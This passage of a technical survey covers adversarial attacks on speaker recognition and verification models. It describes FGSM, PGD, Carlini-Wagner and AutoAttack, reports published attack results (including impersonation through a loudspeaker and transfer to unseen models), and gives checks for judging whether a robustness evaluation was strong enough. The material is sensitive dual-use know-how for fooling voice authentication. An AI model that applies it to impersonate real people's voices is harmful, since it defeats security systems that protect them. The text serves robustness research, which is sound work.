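$$x_{i+1}=\Pi_\varepsilon\Bigl(x_i+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x L(x_i,y)\bigr)\Bigr).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi_\varepsilon$ is the projection, which returns the recording to the nearest point within the budget. In L-infinity, the projection clips each sample to within $\varepsilon$ of its original value, and then to the valid range from −1 to 1. In L2, the attacker steps along $g/\lVert g\rVert_2$ and, if the perturbation exceeds the budget, shrinks all of it by the same factor. Without the projection, a long run would exceed the budget. In the toy example, the attack climbs to the peak at 0.002 in steps of 0.001 and stops there, however large the budget is.

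By convention, BIM starts from the original recording and PGD starts from a random point within the budget, so repeated PGD runs can reach different local maxima. Speaker recognition papers don't always follow this convention. *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* and *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) both describe a PGD that starts from the original recording.

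The step size $\alpha$ and number of steps $K$ have to fit the budget $\varepsilon$. An attack that starts from the original recording can change each sample by at most $K\alpha$, so if $K\alpha<\varepsilon$ it can't use its full budget. Steps that are too large overshoot, as in FGSM.

A common variant, MI-FGSM, adds momentum. It steps along the sign of a running sum of past gradients, each scaled to the same size, so one misleading gradient doesn't reverse the direction.

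### The smallest perturbation that works

FGSM, BIM and PGD fix the size and maximise the damage. The Carlini-Wagner attack fixes the damage and minimises the size. Ideally it would find the smallest $\delta$ that changes the decision, but a gradient method cannot handle that condition directly, so the attack replaces it with a penalty:

$$\min_\delta\ \lVert\delta\rVert_p+c\,\max\Bigl\{z_y(x+\delta)-\max_{k\neq y}z_k(x+\delta)+\kappa,\ 0\Bigr\}.$$

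The penalty stays positive until some wrong speaker leads the true speaker by $\kappa$. After that, only the first term matters and the perturbation shrinks. The constant $c$ weights the penalty against the size of the perturbation. If $c$ is too small, the attack produces a tiny perturbation that doesn't change the decision, and if it is too large, the perturbation is larger than necessary, so the attacker tries several values and keeps the smallest perturbation that succeeded. For impersonation in verification, the penalty becomes $\max\{\theta-S(x+\delta)+\kappa,\,0\}$.

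An attack of this kind with no limit on perturbation size should make an undefended model misclassify nearly every recording, so an accuracy of 0% is not very informative. The useful result is the size of the perturbation the attack needed for each recording.

### The first measurements, from 2020

In *Adversarial Attack and Defense Strategies for Deep Speaker Recognition Systems*, Jati, Hsu and colleagues (2020) compared these attacks on speaker identification. They used 251 speakers from LibriSpeech, a collection of read audiobooks, with 90% of each speaker's recordings for training and 10% for testing. The model was a small convolutional network with 219,000 parameters and a mel-scale front end. Because the front end is differentiable, the gradient reaches the waveform. They perturbed the waveform directly, whereas most earlier work had perturbed acoustic features. All of their attacks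 were untargeted.

| Attack | L-infinity budget | Accuracy | Average SNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 94% | |
| FGSM | 0.002 | 25% | about 30 dB |
| Carlini-Wagner, L-infinity | 0.002 | 2% | about 60 dB |
| PGD, 100 steps of $\varepsilon/5$ | 0.002 | 0% | about 30 dB |
| Carlini-Wagner, L2 | none | 0% | about 75 dB |

FGSM and PGD have the same budget here, so the drop in accuracy from 25% to 0% comes entirely from PGD's stronger search. An evaluator who ran only FGSM would have reported 25% robust accuracy, when the true figure was zero.

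The paper's formula for PGD takes the gradient at the original recording in every step. If implemented as written, it would move each sample in the same direction every time, reach the FGSM perturbation after five steps and stay there. The measured accuracies under PGD and FGSM differ, so the code must have recomputed the gradient at each step, which is the only difference between the two attacks.

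The last row of the table shows how little perturbation the model could tolerate. At an SNR of 75 dB, the perturbation to a three-second clip of ordinary loudness (L2 norm of about 11) has an L2 norm of about 0.002, or 0.000009 per sample. Rounding to 16 bits per sample introduces errors of about that size, so saving the file might destroy some of these perturbations. PGD needed larger perturbations, but it still reduced accuracy to 0% at an SNR of 40 dB, where speech quality stayed above 4 on PESQ, an automatic measure that runs from −0.5 to 4.5.

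Jati and colleagues also varied the budget between 0.0005 and 0.005. As the budget grew, accuracy under FGSM rose and then levelled off, which they called surprising. Overshooting, as in the toy example, would produce this pattern.

Jati and colleagues varied the number of PGD steps only on a model they had retrained on attacked recordings. At a perturbation budget of 0.002, its accuracy was about 48% after 10 steps, 45% after 20 and 43% after 100. They suggest that 20 or 30 steps are enough for the perturbation to reach the budget's limit, after which further steps add little. The undefended model's accuracy was already 0%, so more steps could not have lowered it.

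Perturbations also transferred between architectures. Jati and colleagues trained a second network, an x-vector model about twenty times as large as the first. PGD perturbations computed on the large network cut the small network's accuracy from 98% to 8%, and those computed on the small network cut the large network's accuracy from 87% to 36%. Adding white noise of the same size as the attack to the training data didn't help. Accuracy under FGSM fell from 25% to 17%, and accuracy under PGD stayed at zero.

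*x-Vectors Meet Adversarial Attacks* (Villalba, Zhang and Dehak, 2020) tested three x-vector architectures for speaker verification that had been among the best in recent evaluations. It perturbed the test waveform with FGSM and Carlini-Wagner, and found all three highly vulnerable to a white-box attacker at SNRs from 30 to 60 dB. Perturbations computed on smaller networks also broke a larger one. *Study of Pre-processing Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (Joshi, Villalba and colleagues, 2021) reported the same ranking of attacks on four more networks. FGSM was weak, while BIM and Carlini-Wagner both broke every model.

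Hardly anyone would deploy the networks behind these results today. The main reason to repeat the experiments is that ordinary accuracy has improved a great deal since then, and robustness might have improved with it.

### Recent models without a defence

Bai and colleagues attacked four current verification models on 4,000 trials from VoxCeleb1, half of them target trials. They kept the perturbation budget fixed and varied the number of steps from 5 to 200. The table gives the equal error rate (EER) in per cent under L-infinity projected gradient descent (PGD).

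| Steps | Furthest a sample can move | ECAPA-TDNN | CAM++ | ResNet | SimAMResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.25 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 5 | 12.95 | 11.50 | 9.30 | 7.95 |
| 10 | 10 | 27.90 | 24.55 | 20.15 | 19.15 |
| 20 | 20 | 47.95 | 43.10 | 39.30 | 35.35 |
| 50 | 30 | 70.60 | 68.00 | 65.50 | 58.65 |
| 100 | 30 | 77.90 | 74.70 | 78.25 | 71.55 |
| 200 | 30 | 80.60 | 80.25 | 83.95 | 78.60 |

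The step size was 1 and the budget was 30. These values appear to be in 16-bit audio units, where samples range from −32,768 to 32,767, so the budget would be about 0.0009 on a scale from −1 to 1. The average SNR stayed above 30 dB throughout.

Bai and colleagues describe the number of steps as the strength of the attack, but up to 30 steps it also limits the size of the perturbation. After five steps, no sample can have moved by more than a sixth of the budget. In the upper rows, more steps therefore allow both a larger perturbation and a better search. Only the last three rows show the effect of the search alone, and the EER of ECAPA-TDNN still rises by ten points across them. Stopping at 50 steps would have underestimated the attack, even though every sample could already reach the limit well before then.

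The models' robustness ranking also changes with the number of steps. ResNet looks more robust than ECAPA-TDNN from 5 to 50 steps but less robust at 100 and 200. SimAMResNet has the lowest EER in every row, but its lead over ECAPA-TDNN shrinks to two points by 200 steps. A ranking at 20 steps would mostly reflect how fast the attack progresses on each model.

The other two white-box attacks in the study produced similar EERs. After 200 steps, ECAPA-TDNN had an EER of 81.20% under MI-FGSM and 81.50% under PGD with an L2 budget. Bai and colleagues recomputed the EER on the attacked trials, so none of these figures is the rate at which a deployed system would accept impostors. They did report a success rate at a fixed threshold for FAKEBOB, the attack that needs only scores. ECAPA-TDNN accepted 76.60% of FAKEBOB's attempts, which had a budget more than five times PGD's.

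FGSM also adds more noise than PGD because it changes every audio sample by the full budget, whereas PGD changes many samples by less. In *An Effective Energy Mask-based Adversarial Evasion Attacks against Misclassification in Speaker Recognition* (2026), recordings perturbed to attack ECAPA-TDNN had an SNR of 27.66 dB with FGSM and 29.87 dB with PGD.

### Through a loudspeaker, and against an unseen model

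*Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* measures impersonation at a fixed threshold, which makes its experiments easier to interpret. It tests four verification models: ECAPA-TDNN, an x-vector network, a ResNet, and RawNet3, which learns its front end from the raw waveform. The models had EERs between 1.03% and 2.08% on VoxCeleb1. The attacks used clips of about four seconds from 5,669 speakers in Libri-Light, another audiobook collection.

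The attack was PGD on the cosine score, with an L-infinity budget of 0.01 and at most 20 steps of 0.0005. Twenty steps add up to exactly 0.01, so a sample reaches the limit only if its gradient has the same sign at every step. The attack also stopped as soon as the score passed the threshold.

The study used ensemble PGD to attack a model without access to it. In each round, the attacker takes a step against each of the other three models in turn. The rounds repeat until all three models accept the recording or the attack reaches its step limit. A perturbation that fools three different networks may exploit something they share with the fourth.

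The table gives success rates in per cent. The loudspeaker figures are averages over nine combinations of three loudspeakers and three phones.

| | ECAPA-TDNN | x-vector | ResNet | RawNet3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean EER on Libri-Light | 1.15 | 1.45 | 1.01 | 0.95 |
| White-box PGD, direct input | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| White-box PGD, loudspeaker | 100 | 100 | 100 | 33.5 |
| Best single other model, direct input | 56.7 | 78.2 | 49.1 | 72.0 |
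| Three other models, direct input | 70.3 | 88.2 | 66.7 | 88.9 |
| Three other models, loudspeaker | 57.8 | 75.8 | 60.3 | 79.5 |

White-box PGD succeeded every time on direct input, so the result at this budget can't distinguish between the four models. *AdvSV* (2023), an earlier version of the dataset, noted that a white-box attack should reach 100% success if it runs for enough steps.

Transfer does distinguish them, and its success depends heavily on the substitute model. Perturbations computed on ECAPA-TDNN fooled RawNet3 72% of the time, while those computed on RawNet3 fooled ECAPA-TDNN only 14.3% of the time. Using three substitute models instead of the best single one raised the success rate by 14.5 points on average. Higher rates are probably possible within the same budget, because the attack stopped once the substitute models accepted the recording and didn't use the remaining budget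 to raise the scores further.

Playing the attacks through a loudspeaker barely reduced their success against any model except RawNet3. The study attributes this exception to RawNet3's learned front end, which it describes as less robust to the distortions of playback and recording than features modelled on human hearing. That can't be the whole explanation, because perturbations computed on RawNet3 together with two other models still fooled RawNet3 through the loudspeaker 80% to 89% of the time, and those computed without RawNet3 fooled it 79.5% of the time. Fooling several models usually takes more steps than fooling one, so the stopping rule may have left the perturbations computed on RawNet3 alone too weak to survive playback.

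A further experiment fits this reading. The study trained a network to imitate the loudspeaker and the phone, and let the attack stop only when the model accepted the imitated recording. Success against RawNet3 through a real loudspeaker rose from 33.5% to 66.9%, and success against ECAPA-TDNN as the unseen model rose from 57.8% to 75.8%. The attack uses the imitation network only to set its starting point and decide when to stop, not to compute its gradient, so part of the improvement may come from running longer.

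All recordings took place in a soundproof studio, with the phone 30 centimetres from the loudspeaker. A noisy street or a telephone line would presumably lower the success rates. The budget of 0.01 is also generous, since it allows an SNR as low as about 14 dB.

### Plotting accuracy against the budget

Testing at a single budget measures accuracy at only one attack strength, and in the studies above that measurement is often uninformative. Jati and colleagues had already reduced their model's accuracy to 0% at their smallest budget, 0.0005 (an SNR of 40 dB). Accuracy for that model is 94% at a budget of zero and 0% from 0.0005 onwards, with no measurements in between. The over-the-air study has the same problem at 0.01.

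Plotting accuracy against the attack budget shows where accuracy falls. The horizontal axis gives $\varepsilon$ in a stated norm, preferably on a logarithmic scale with a separate mark for zero, and the vertical axis gives empirical robust accuracy over all test recordings. For L-infinity, 0.00003 is a sensible first budget because it is the smallest change that 16-bit audio can store. Doubling it four times gives about 0.0005. The evaluator should use the same recordings at every budget, scale the step size with $\varepsilon$ as Jati and colleagues did, and keep the number of steps constant. With a fixed step size, the attack would search too coarsely at small budgets and might never reach the edge of large ones.

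In an invented example, an evaluator attacks 100 recordings and finds these accuracies:

| L-infinity budget | FGSM | PGD, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 95% |
| 0.00003 | 81% | 78% |
| 0.00006 | 64% | 52% |
| 0.000125 | 45% | 21% |
| 0.00025 | 31% | 4% |
| 0.0005 | 26% | 0% |
| 0.001 | 34% | 0% |

The budget grows down each column, and the search improves across each row. At a budget of 0.00025, replacing FGSM with PGD lowers the same model's accuracy from 31% to 4%.

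Both columns are upper bounds on true robust accuracy. The PGD column is lower at every attack strength, so it is the better of the two to report, but the share of recordings recognized correctly under both attacks would be better still. The curve's label should include the number of PGD steps, since a longer run might lower the curve further.

The rise in accuracy under FGSM from 26% to 34% must be an artifact of the attack. Every perturbation within 0.0005 is also within 0.001, so a recording that failed at 0.0005 must also count as a failure at 0.001. FGSM misses some of these failures at 0.001 because it moves every sample by the full budget and never tries the smaller perturbation that worked before. Counting each recording as a failure at every budget above the one where it first failed corrects this and guarantees that the accuracy curve never rises.

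One run of the Carlini-Wagner attack gives the whole curve of accuracy against $\varepsilon$. For each recording, the evaluator notes the norm of the smallest successful perturbation, or zero if the model already got the recording wrong. The accuracy at $\varepsilon$ is the share of recordings for which this norm exceeds $\varepsilon$. An L2 run gives an L2 curve, which can't be plotted on the same axis as the values in the table above.

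The budget at which accuracy falls to half, about 0.00006 for PGD in the example, is a convenient summary of the curve but doesn't show its shape. One model's accuracy may stay high under tiny perturbations and then drop sharply, while another's falls steadily from the start. The two curves can therefore cross, so that neither model is more robust at every budget. Small differences between curves may also be due to chance. With 100 recordings, the 95% confidence interval for an accuracy near 50% extends about ten percentage points either way, and with 1,000 recordings about three.

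Verification needs two curves, one for false acceptances and one for false rejections, both measured at the operator's fixed threshold. At zero budget, they equal the system's ordinary error rates, and unlike accuracy, they rise as the budget grows.

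## Checking whether the attack was strong enough

A recording can survive a gradient attack for two reasons. Either no perturbation within the budget changes the model's decision, or some perturbation does and the attack missed it. Empirical robust accuracy counts both kinds of recording:

$$A_{\text{emp}}(\varepsilon)=A_{\text{true}}(\varepsilon)+\text{share of recordings that are vulnerable but unbroken}.$$

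The last term makes the empirical figure only an upper bound. An evaluator can reduce this term with a better search, and can sometimes prove that it is above zero. Using attacks alone, an evaluator can prove that it is zero only when the measured accuracy has fallen to zero. Accuracy quickly reaches zero on undefended speaker models at the usual budgets, so the quality of the attack matters most at smaller budgets, where accuracy is still falling, and on models with a defence.

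### How an attack misses vulnerable recordings

Too few steps leave part of the budget unused. With a step size of $\alpha=\varepsilon/5$, three steps from the original recording cover at most 60% of the distance to the limit. Five steps can cover all of it, but only for samples whose gradient has the same sign at every step. If the sign reverses for one step, the sample moves only 60% of the way, because four steps forward and one back make a net three. *Voting for the right answer* used five steps of $\varepsilon/5$ against two verification models. At a budget of 5 (apparently in 16-bit units, or about 0.00015), one model accepted 71.83% of impostors at its original threshold. More steps would probably have raised that rate.

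An attack can also keep finding more damaging perturbations after they reach the size limit. *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) reports a PGD attack on an i-vector system that had to identify ten enrolled speakers, with a budget of $\varepsilon = 0.002$ and steps of $\varepsilon/5$. The average cross-entropy loss was 45.9 after 10 steps, 58.4 after 30 and 67.1 after 100. The SNR stayed at about 31.4 dB from 30 steps onwards, so the perturbation had stopped growing while the loss kept rising. Accuracy was already 0% after 10 steps, so the extra steps didn't change the result, though they might have at a smaller budget.

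A fixed step size can weaken an attack by being too small or too large. One of the rules that Chen and colleagues tried was $\alpha=\varepsilon/(5K)$, where $K$ is the number of steps. With this rule, an attack that starts from the original recording can use at most a fifth of its budget, whatever $K$ is. Steps that are too large jump back and forth across a maximum. Croce and Hein ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 steps on robust image classifiers, with seven step sizes from $2\varepsilon$ down to $\varepsilon/100$. At every step size, the loss levelled off below the value that their own method reached. So a loss that stops rising with more steps can mean that the attack is stuck.

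The attack can also get stuck because of where it started. *Adversarial Attacks on Spoofing Countermeasures of automatic speaker verification* (2019), which attacked detectors of fake speech, describes the usual remedy, random restarts. The attacker picks a random point within the budget, runs PGD from there, repeats this several times and keeps the result with the highest loss. If a random start has a 30% chance of leading to a successful perturbation for some recording, one start fails 70% of the time, but ten independent starts all fail only 2.8% of the time. If the chance per start is 1%, all ten still fail 90% of the time. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences that grew out of image classification, report that at least ten starting points work well. The step count has to allow for random starts, because an audio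 sample that starts at one limit of the budget needs ten steps of $\varepsilon/5$ to reach the other.

In identification, the attacker can also target particular wrong speakers in turn. This can help even when any wrong answer counts as a success, because a single untargeted run often settles on a poor search direction. Croce and Hein compared untargeted runs from five random starts with targeted runs at the nine highest-scoring wrong classes. On all their datasets except handwritten digits, the targeted runs left lower accuracy in 35 of 36 cases. On one model, accuracy was 48.41% under the untargeted runs and 35.93% under the targeted runs.

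An attack can fail because its loss is saturated. The gradient of cross-entropy weights the gradient of the true speaker's score by $1-p_y$ and that of every other speaker's score by that speaker's probability, and all of these weights approach zero as the model becomes certain. In 32-bit arithmetic, $p_y$ rounds to exactly 1 once the true speaker's score leads by about 17, and at a lead of about 100 the other probabilities also round to zero. The gradient and its sign are then zero, so the attack never changes the recording. Croce and Hein found that an image classifier with a clean accuracy of 81.30% kept 79.67% under an attack using cross-entropy but only 41.16% under one using a different loss. Dividing the model's scores by a constant, which doesn't change its decisions, made ordinary PGD much more effective.

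Cosine scores multiplied by 30 can differ by at most 60, and usually differ by far less, so complete saturation is unlikely. Probabilistic linear discriminant analysis scores have no such limit. In the i-vector experiment above, after 100 steps of PGD, a wrong speaker's score exceeded the true speaker's by 67 on average. An evaluator should therefore check the range of the scores and count how many entries of the gradient are exactly zero. An attack on verification that optimizes the cosine score directly avoids saturation because it doesn't use probabilities.

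An attack run in a different norm from the stated budget may search the wrong set of perturbations. On a three-second clip, any perturbation within an L-infinity budget of 0.001 is also within an L2 budget of 0.22, so a successful attack counts in both norms. But the attack can't put most of its energy into a few samples, as the L2 budget allows, so it may miss perturbations that would succeed. If the L-infinity budget is 0.01 instead, the L2 norm can reach 2.2, and a successful attack may exceed the L2 budget of 0.22. The network that Jati and colleagues retrained on L-infinity attacks kept 43% accuracy under PGD in that norm, but only 9% under the Carlini-Wagner attack in L2. The Carlini-Wagner attack had no size limit, so the 9% doesn't refer to any particular L2 budget.

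### Scoring several attacks together

Attacks with different weaknesses miss different recordings, so an evaluator should combine their results recording by recording. For a set of attacks $\mathcal{A}$, where $a(x_i)$ is the perturbed recording that attack $a$ produces,

$$A_{\text{joint}}(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{m}\,\#\bigl\{i : F(a(x_i))=y_i\ \text{ for every } a\in\mathcal{A}\bigr\}.$$

Suppose three attacks break 40, 45 and 50 of 100 recordings, giving separate accuracies of 60%, 55% and 50%. If 70 different recordings fail under at least one attack, the joint accuracy is 30%. This figure can't be calculated from the three totals because it depends on how much the failures overlap. The joint accuracy would be 50% if the weaker attacks broke only recordings that the strongest one also broke, and zero if the overlap were as small as possible. The evaluator therefore has to keep the result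 for every recording, including any that the model gets wrong without a perturbation.

Real attacks usually overlap much more than in this example. Carlini and colleagues note that the strongest single attack often comes close to the joint figure. Similarly, in Croce and Hein's main table, combining four attacks lowered the accuracy of non-random models by at most about 2.2 points compared with the best of the four. The best attack varied from model to model, however. One classifier's accuracy fell from 93.52% on clean inputs to 89.48% under the cross-entropy attack and to 0% under another. Running several attacks mainly guards against choosing one that is weak against the model being tested.

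Some speaker models also show large differences between attacks. The i-vector system of Chen and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 99.8%. With the same L-infinity budget for each attack, its accuracy fell to 42.3% under FGSM, 19.8% under FAKEBOB and 0% under PGD. Adding the other two attacks to PGD therefore does not change the joint result.

Joint scoring counts false successes along with real ones, and a few false ones can push the result below the true robust accuracy. The evaluator should compute the norm of each successful perturbation, save the recording in the format the system accepts, and run the model on it again. Chen and colleagues saved every attacked recording as 16-bit audio before scoring it. Under the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack with no safety margin, the system still recognised 6.5% of recordings correctly, perhaps because rounding had undone the smallest perturbations. With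 a margin of 2, it recognised none of them correctly.

Running extra attacks can take less computation than it seems. Once the evaluator has confirmed that one attack broke a recording, later attacks can skip that recording.

### AutoAttack

AutoAttack is Croce and Hein's ensemble of four attacks on image classifiers. It counts an image as robust only if all four fail.

| Attack | Search | Effort per image |
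|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | Raises the cross-entropy loss within the budget | 100 steps |
| Targeted APGD-DLR | Aims at nine wrong classes in turn, with a loss that can't saturate through scaling | 900 steps |
| Targeted FAB | Looks for the smallest perturbation that reaches each of nine wrong classes | 900 steps |
| Square Attack | Tries random changes and uses only the model's scores | 5,000 queries |

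APGD, or Auto-PGD, is PGD with momentum and a step size that shrinks automatically, so the search starts wide and becomes local. The first steps are $2\varepsilon$, large enough to cross the whole permitted range. In a run of 100 steps, APGD checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, it halves the step size and returns to the best point so far. It does the same if the best loss hasn't improved since the last check, unless it halved the step size at that check.

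The second attack uses the difference of logits ratio (DLR), where logits are the model's scores before it turns them into probabilities. If $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores, the untargeted version is

$$L_{\text{DLR}}=-\frac{z_y-\max_{k\neq y}z_k}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}.$$

If the true speaker scores 8 and the rivals score 5 and 2, the loss is $-3/6=-0.5$. Multiplying all the scores by 100 leaves the loss unchanged but would make the cross-entropy gradient vanish. The targeted version replaces the highest-scoring rival with a chosen class and uses a slightly different denominator.

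The new loss, DLR, lowered accuracy more than the automatic step size did. With cross-entropy loss, average accuracy over 43 image classifiers was 54.84% under the best fixed-step version of PGD and 54.00% under APGD. Switching APGD's loss to DLR lowered the average to 48.53%.

Croce and Hein fixed all of AutoAttack's settings because they found that even papers trying to follow published guidelines could fail to evaluate a defence properly. Fixed settings prevent evaluators from tuning an attack badly, by accident or otherwise, and make results on different models comparable. A year earlier, Carlini and colleagues warned against relying on default settings, since these may fail against a new defence. The two positions are reasonably compatible if AutoAttack is the minimum that an evaluator should run, which is how Croce and Hein describe it.

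AutoAttack is still widely used for images. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) calls it the standard tool of RobustBench, a public ranking of defended classifiers, and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) presents it as a response to advice from Carlini and colleagues. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) explains that RobustBench also allows for stronger attacks by listing the best known accuracy next to the accuracy under AutoAttack. That paper builds its ensemble by automatically selecting from AutoAttack's components. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) builds ensembles from attacks that, like Carlini-Wagner, search for the smallest successful perturbation.

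Speaker recognition studies mostly assemble their own sets of attacks, such as the seven that Chen and colleagues implemented. AutoAttack should be fairly easy to adapt for speaker identification. It takes inputs between 0 and 1, so audio between −1 and 1 has to be shifted and halved, and the perturbation budget must be halved too. Without this rescaling, AutoAttack would clip the waveform's negative values to 0. The default settings also need at least ten speakers because they target nine wrong ones.

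Verification needs more work because it produces only one score. An evaluator can treat the score $S$ and the threshold $\theta$ as the scores of two classes, then run APGD, FAB and a random search on the difference between them. The DLR loss cannot be used because it needs a third class.

### Checks that reveal a weak attack

The checks below come largely from Carlini and colleagues. Each compares two results whose order is known in advance, so getting the wrong order suggests a flaw in the attack and is not evidence that the model is robust.

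| Expected result | Likely cause if it fails |
|---|---|
| Accuracy does not rise as the budget grows | Steps that overshoot |
| Accuracy reaches zero at very large budgets | A saturated loss, a gradient that doesn't reach the waveform, or a coding error |
| Accuracy stops falling as steps and restarts are added | Too short a search |
| PGD does at least as much damage as FGSM | A poor step size or a coding error |
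| A white-box attack does at least as much damage as transfer or a query-only attack | Misleading gradients, or an attack that stops too early |
| A gradient attack does more damage than random noise of the same size | Gradients that carry no useful information |

The evaluator can calculate how large a budget to use for the large-budget test. At an L-infinity budget of 2, the attacker can replace any recording with any other, so accuracy has to be zero. At a budget equal to the recording's peak, which is well below 2, the attacker can reduce the recording to silence. A model that gives silence a single answer can then be right for only one speaker. In L2, two unrelated three-second recordings of ordinary loudness are about 15.5 apart, so accuracy should be close to zero at a budget of 16. In verification, false acceptances must reach 100% once the budget is large enough for the attacker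 to substitute the enrolment recording. None of these budgets is realistic, but if an attack fails where a successful one must exist, its results at smaller budgets can't be trusted.

The 9% accuracy that Jati and colleagues measured under an L2 attack with no size limit fails this test. Those recordings can't all have been robust to perturbations of any size, so the search must have missed some successful perturbations. The result still shows that the model was vulnerable to L2 attacks, but it understates how vulnerable the model was.

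To test whether the search was long enough, Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps and seeing whether more attacks succeed. The attack of Bai and colleagues on ResNet fails this test, since the equal error rate was still rising between 100 and 200 steps. Few realistic attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000, so saving computation is a poor reason to stop early. An attack's success rate can also level off because the step size is poorly chosen, so the evaluator should repeat the test with a smaller and a larger step size.

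A white-box attacker could also run the transfer attack, so a white-box attack that does worse than transfer is too weak. Jati and colleagues report an example but don't discuss it. FGSM perturbations computed on their small network reduced its accuracy to 19%, while those computed on the larger x-vector network reduced it to 16%. PGD, which takes multiple steps, reduced the small network's accuracy to 0%, so the weakness came from FGSM's single step. The white-box attack on RawNet3 through a loudspeaker also did worse than transfer, probably because it stopped at the first success.

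Overall totals can hide such failures. Carlini and colleagues advise looking at the individual examples that a transfer or query-only attack breaks but the white-box attack doesn't. There should be very few. If there are many, the evaluator should find out what they have in common before trusting the white-box result. The evaluator should count these examples as broken in any case.

It also helps to test the attack code on a model where the largest possible change in the score is known. A linear verification score is ideal, because the largest change within an L-infinity budget is exactly $\varepsilon\sum_i|g_i|$, provided that no sample hits the end of the valid range. PGD with enough steps should reproduce that number. If it falls short, the code is wrong, and its results on real speaker models are unreliable.

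An attack can pass every check and still miss vulnerable recordings. Carlini and colleagues call their list of checks neither necessary nor sufficient, and expect that some completely ineffective defences would pass every one.

### Three attacks on the same codecs

Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026) show in *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* how much a conclusion can depend on the attack. They placed neural codecs in front of two speech transcription models, Whisper and wav2vec 2.0, and measured the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. They report no results on speaker recognition.

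A neural codec compresses speech into codes and then reconstructs it. The codecs in the study choose the nearest vector from a learned list called a codebook, then use more codebooks in turn, each correcting the error left by the one before. Using only a few codebooks gives a coarse reconstruction that may remove a perturbation along with some of the speech, while using many preserves both. Small changes in the input usually don't change which vector is nearest, so the gradient through this choice is zero almost everywhere and an attacker needs a substitute for it.

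Prescott and colleagues compared three versions of PGD, all with 100 steps of $\varepsilon/40$, a random start and no restarts. The first ignored the codec when computing the perturbation. The second ran the codec but computed the gradient as though the codec left the signal unchanged, and averaged over eight noisy copies. The third, SoftVQ-PGD, replaced the nearest codebook vector with a weighted average of all the codebook vectors, and gradually shifted the weights towards the nearest one. Final scoring always used the real codec.

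Whisper's word error rate was 5.25% without a codec or an attack. At a budget of 0.001, the attack that ignored the codec produced rates of 8.94% to 11.07%, depending on the codec. The attack that accounted for the codec had five times the budget but produced only 7.03% to 7.10%. This fails the same kind of check as the transfer comparison, because an attacker who knows about the codec could do at least as well by reusing the first attack's perturbations. The second attack covered 500 of the 1,000 recordings, but the reported confidence intervals don't overlap, so the smaller sample probably doesn't explain the difference.

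The loss supported the same conclusion. It barely changed during the second attack, even at larger budgets, but changed much more during SoftVQ-PGD. At a budget of 0.005, SoftVQ-PGD also caused substantially more word errors than either of the other two attacks when the codec used a small or moderate number of codebooks.

The best number of codebooks also depended on the attack. Under the attack that ignored the codec, a moderate number often gave the fewest errors. Under SoftVQ-PGD, errors mostly fell or levelled off as codebooks were added, although one pairing of codec and model behaved differently. Choosing the number from the first result would therefore have been a mistake against an attacker who knew about the codec.

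SoftVQ-PGD has the weaknesses of any single attack. Prescott and colleagues used one schedule for sharpening the weights, without tuning it for each codec, and say their results are not worst-case estimates. Restarts and a better schedule could raise the word error rates further.

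## Testing systems that have a defence

The codecs that Prescott and colleagues tested are one kind of defence. A defence should reduce the number of recordings for which a harmful perturbation exists within the budget, but it may only make those perturbations harder to find by following the gradient. Either effect raises accuracy under a standard attack, so an evaluator needs an adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence, to tell them apart.

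### What developers add to a speaker model

Adversarial training changes the model's parameters $w$. Developers attack each batch of training recordings and train the model on the results, which approximates

$$\min_w\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Bigl[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}L(x+\delta,y;w)\Bigr].$$

Adversarial training approximates the inner maximum with a short attack, often ten-step PGD. Running this attack makes training much slower, and the model may resist only attacks similar to the ones it trained on.

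Joshi and colleagues trained a model on FGSM attacks with a budget of 0.1. It recognised 46.4% of clean recordings but 96.1% of those attacked by FGSM at the same budget. True robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, so the 96.1% doesn't measure robustness. FGSM uses the correct speaker label to compute its perturbation, and the model had probably learned to infer the speaker from the perturbation. Its accuracy under BIM was 37.5%.

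Purification processes every incoming recording to try to destroy any perturbation, without changing the model. The processing can be simple, such as adding noise or applying MP3 compression, or elaborate, such as resynthesising the speech with a generative network. Detection examines every recording and rejects the suspicious ones.

### How a defence can block the search

Some purifiers have no useful gradient. SpeakerGuard, a platform for testing defences that Chen and colleagues built in 2022, includes one that rounds every sample to the nearest multiple of 512 in 16-bit units. A tiny change to a sample usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. The purifier is still vulnerable, because the platform's attack budget of 0.002 is about 65 of these units. If sample values are spread evenly, about a quarter of them lie within 65 units of a rounding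 boundary, and pushing one across changes the rounded value by 512, nearly eight times the budget.

A defence that adds fresh noise to each recording makes the attacker's gradients unreliable, because the attacker computes a gradient for one draw of the noise and the system uses another. Suppose the average gradient for one audio sample is 0.01, but individual draws scatter around it with a standard deviation of 0.05. A single draw then has the right sign only 58% of the time, so the attack moves many samples the wrong way.

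Long generative chains can make the gradient numerically useless. A diffusion model turns noise into speech over many steps, each of which runs a neural network. If every step shrank the gradient tenfold, 50 steps would shrink it by a factor of $10^{50}$, and 32-bit arithmetic would round it to zero. Defense-GAN is also hard for an attacker to differentiate through, because it runs an optimisation on each recording to find the generator input whose output is closest to that recording.

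Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) described these effects in image classifiers in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) urges researchers to design the attack around the defence's weakest part.

### Getting a usable gradient back

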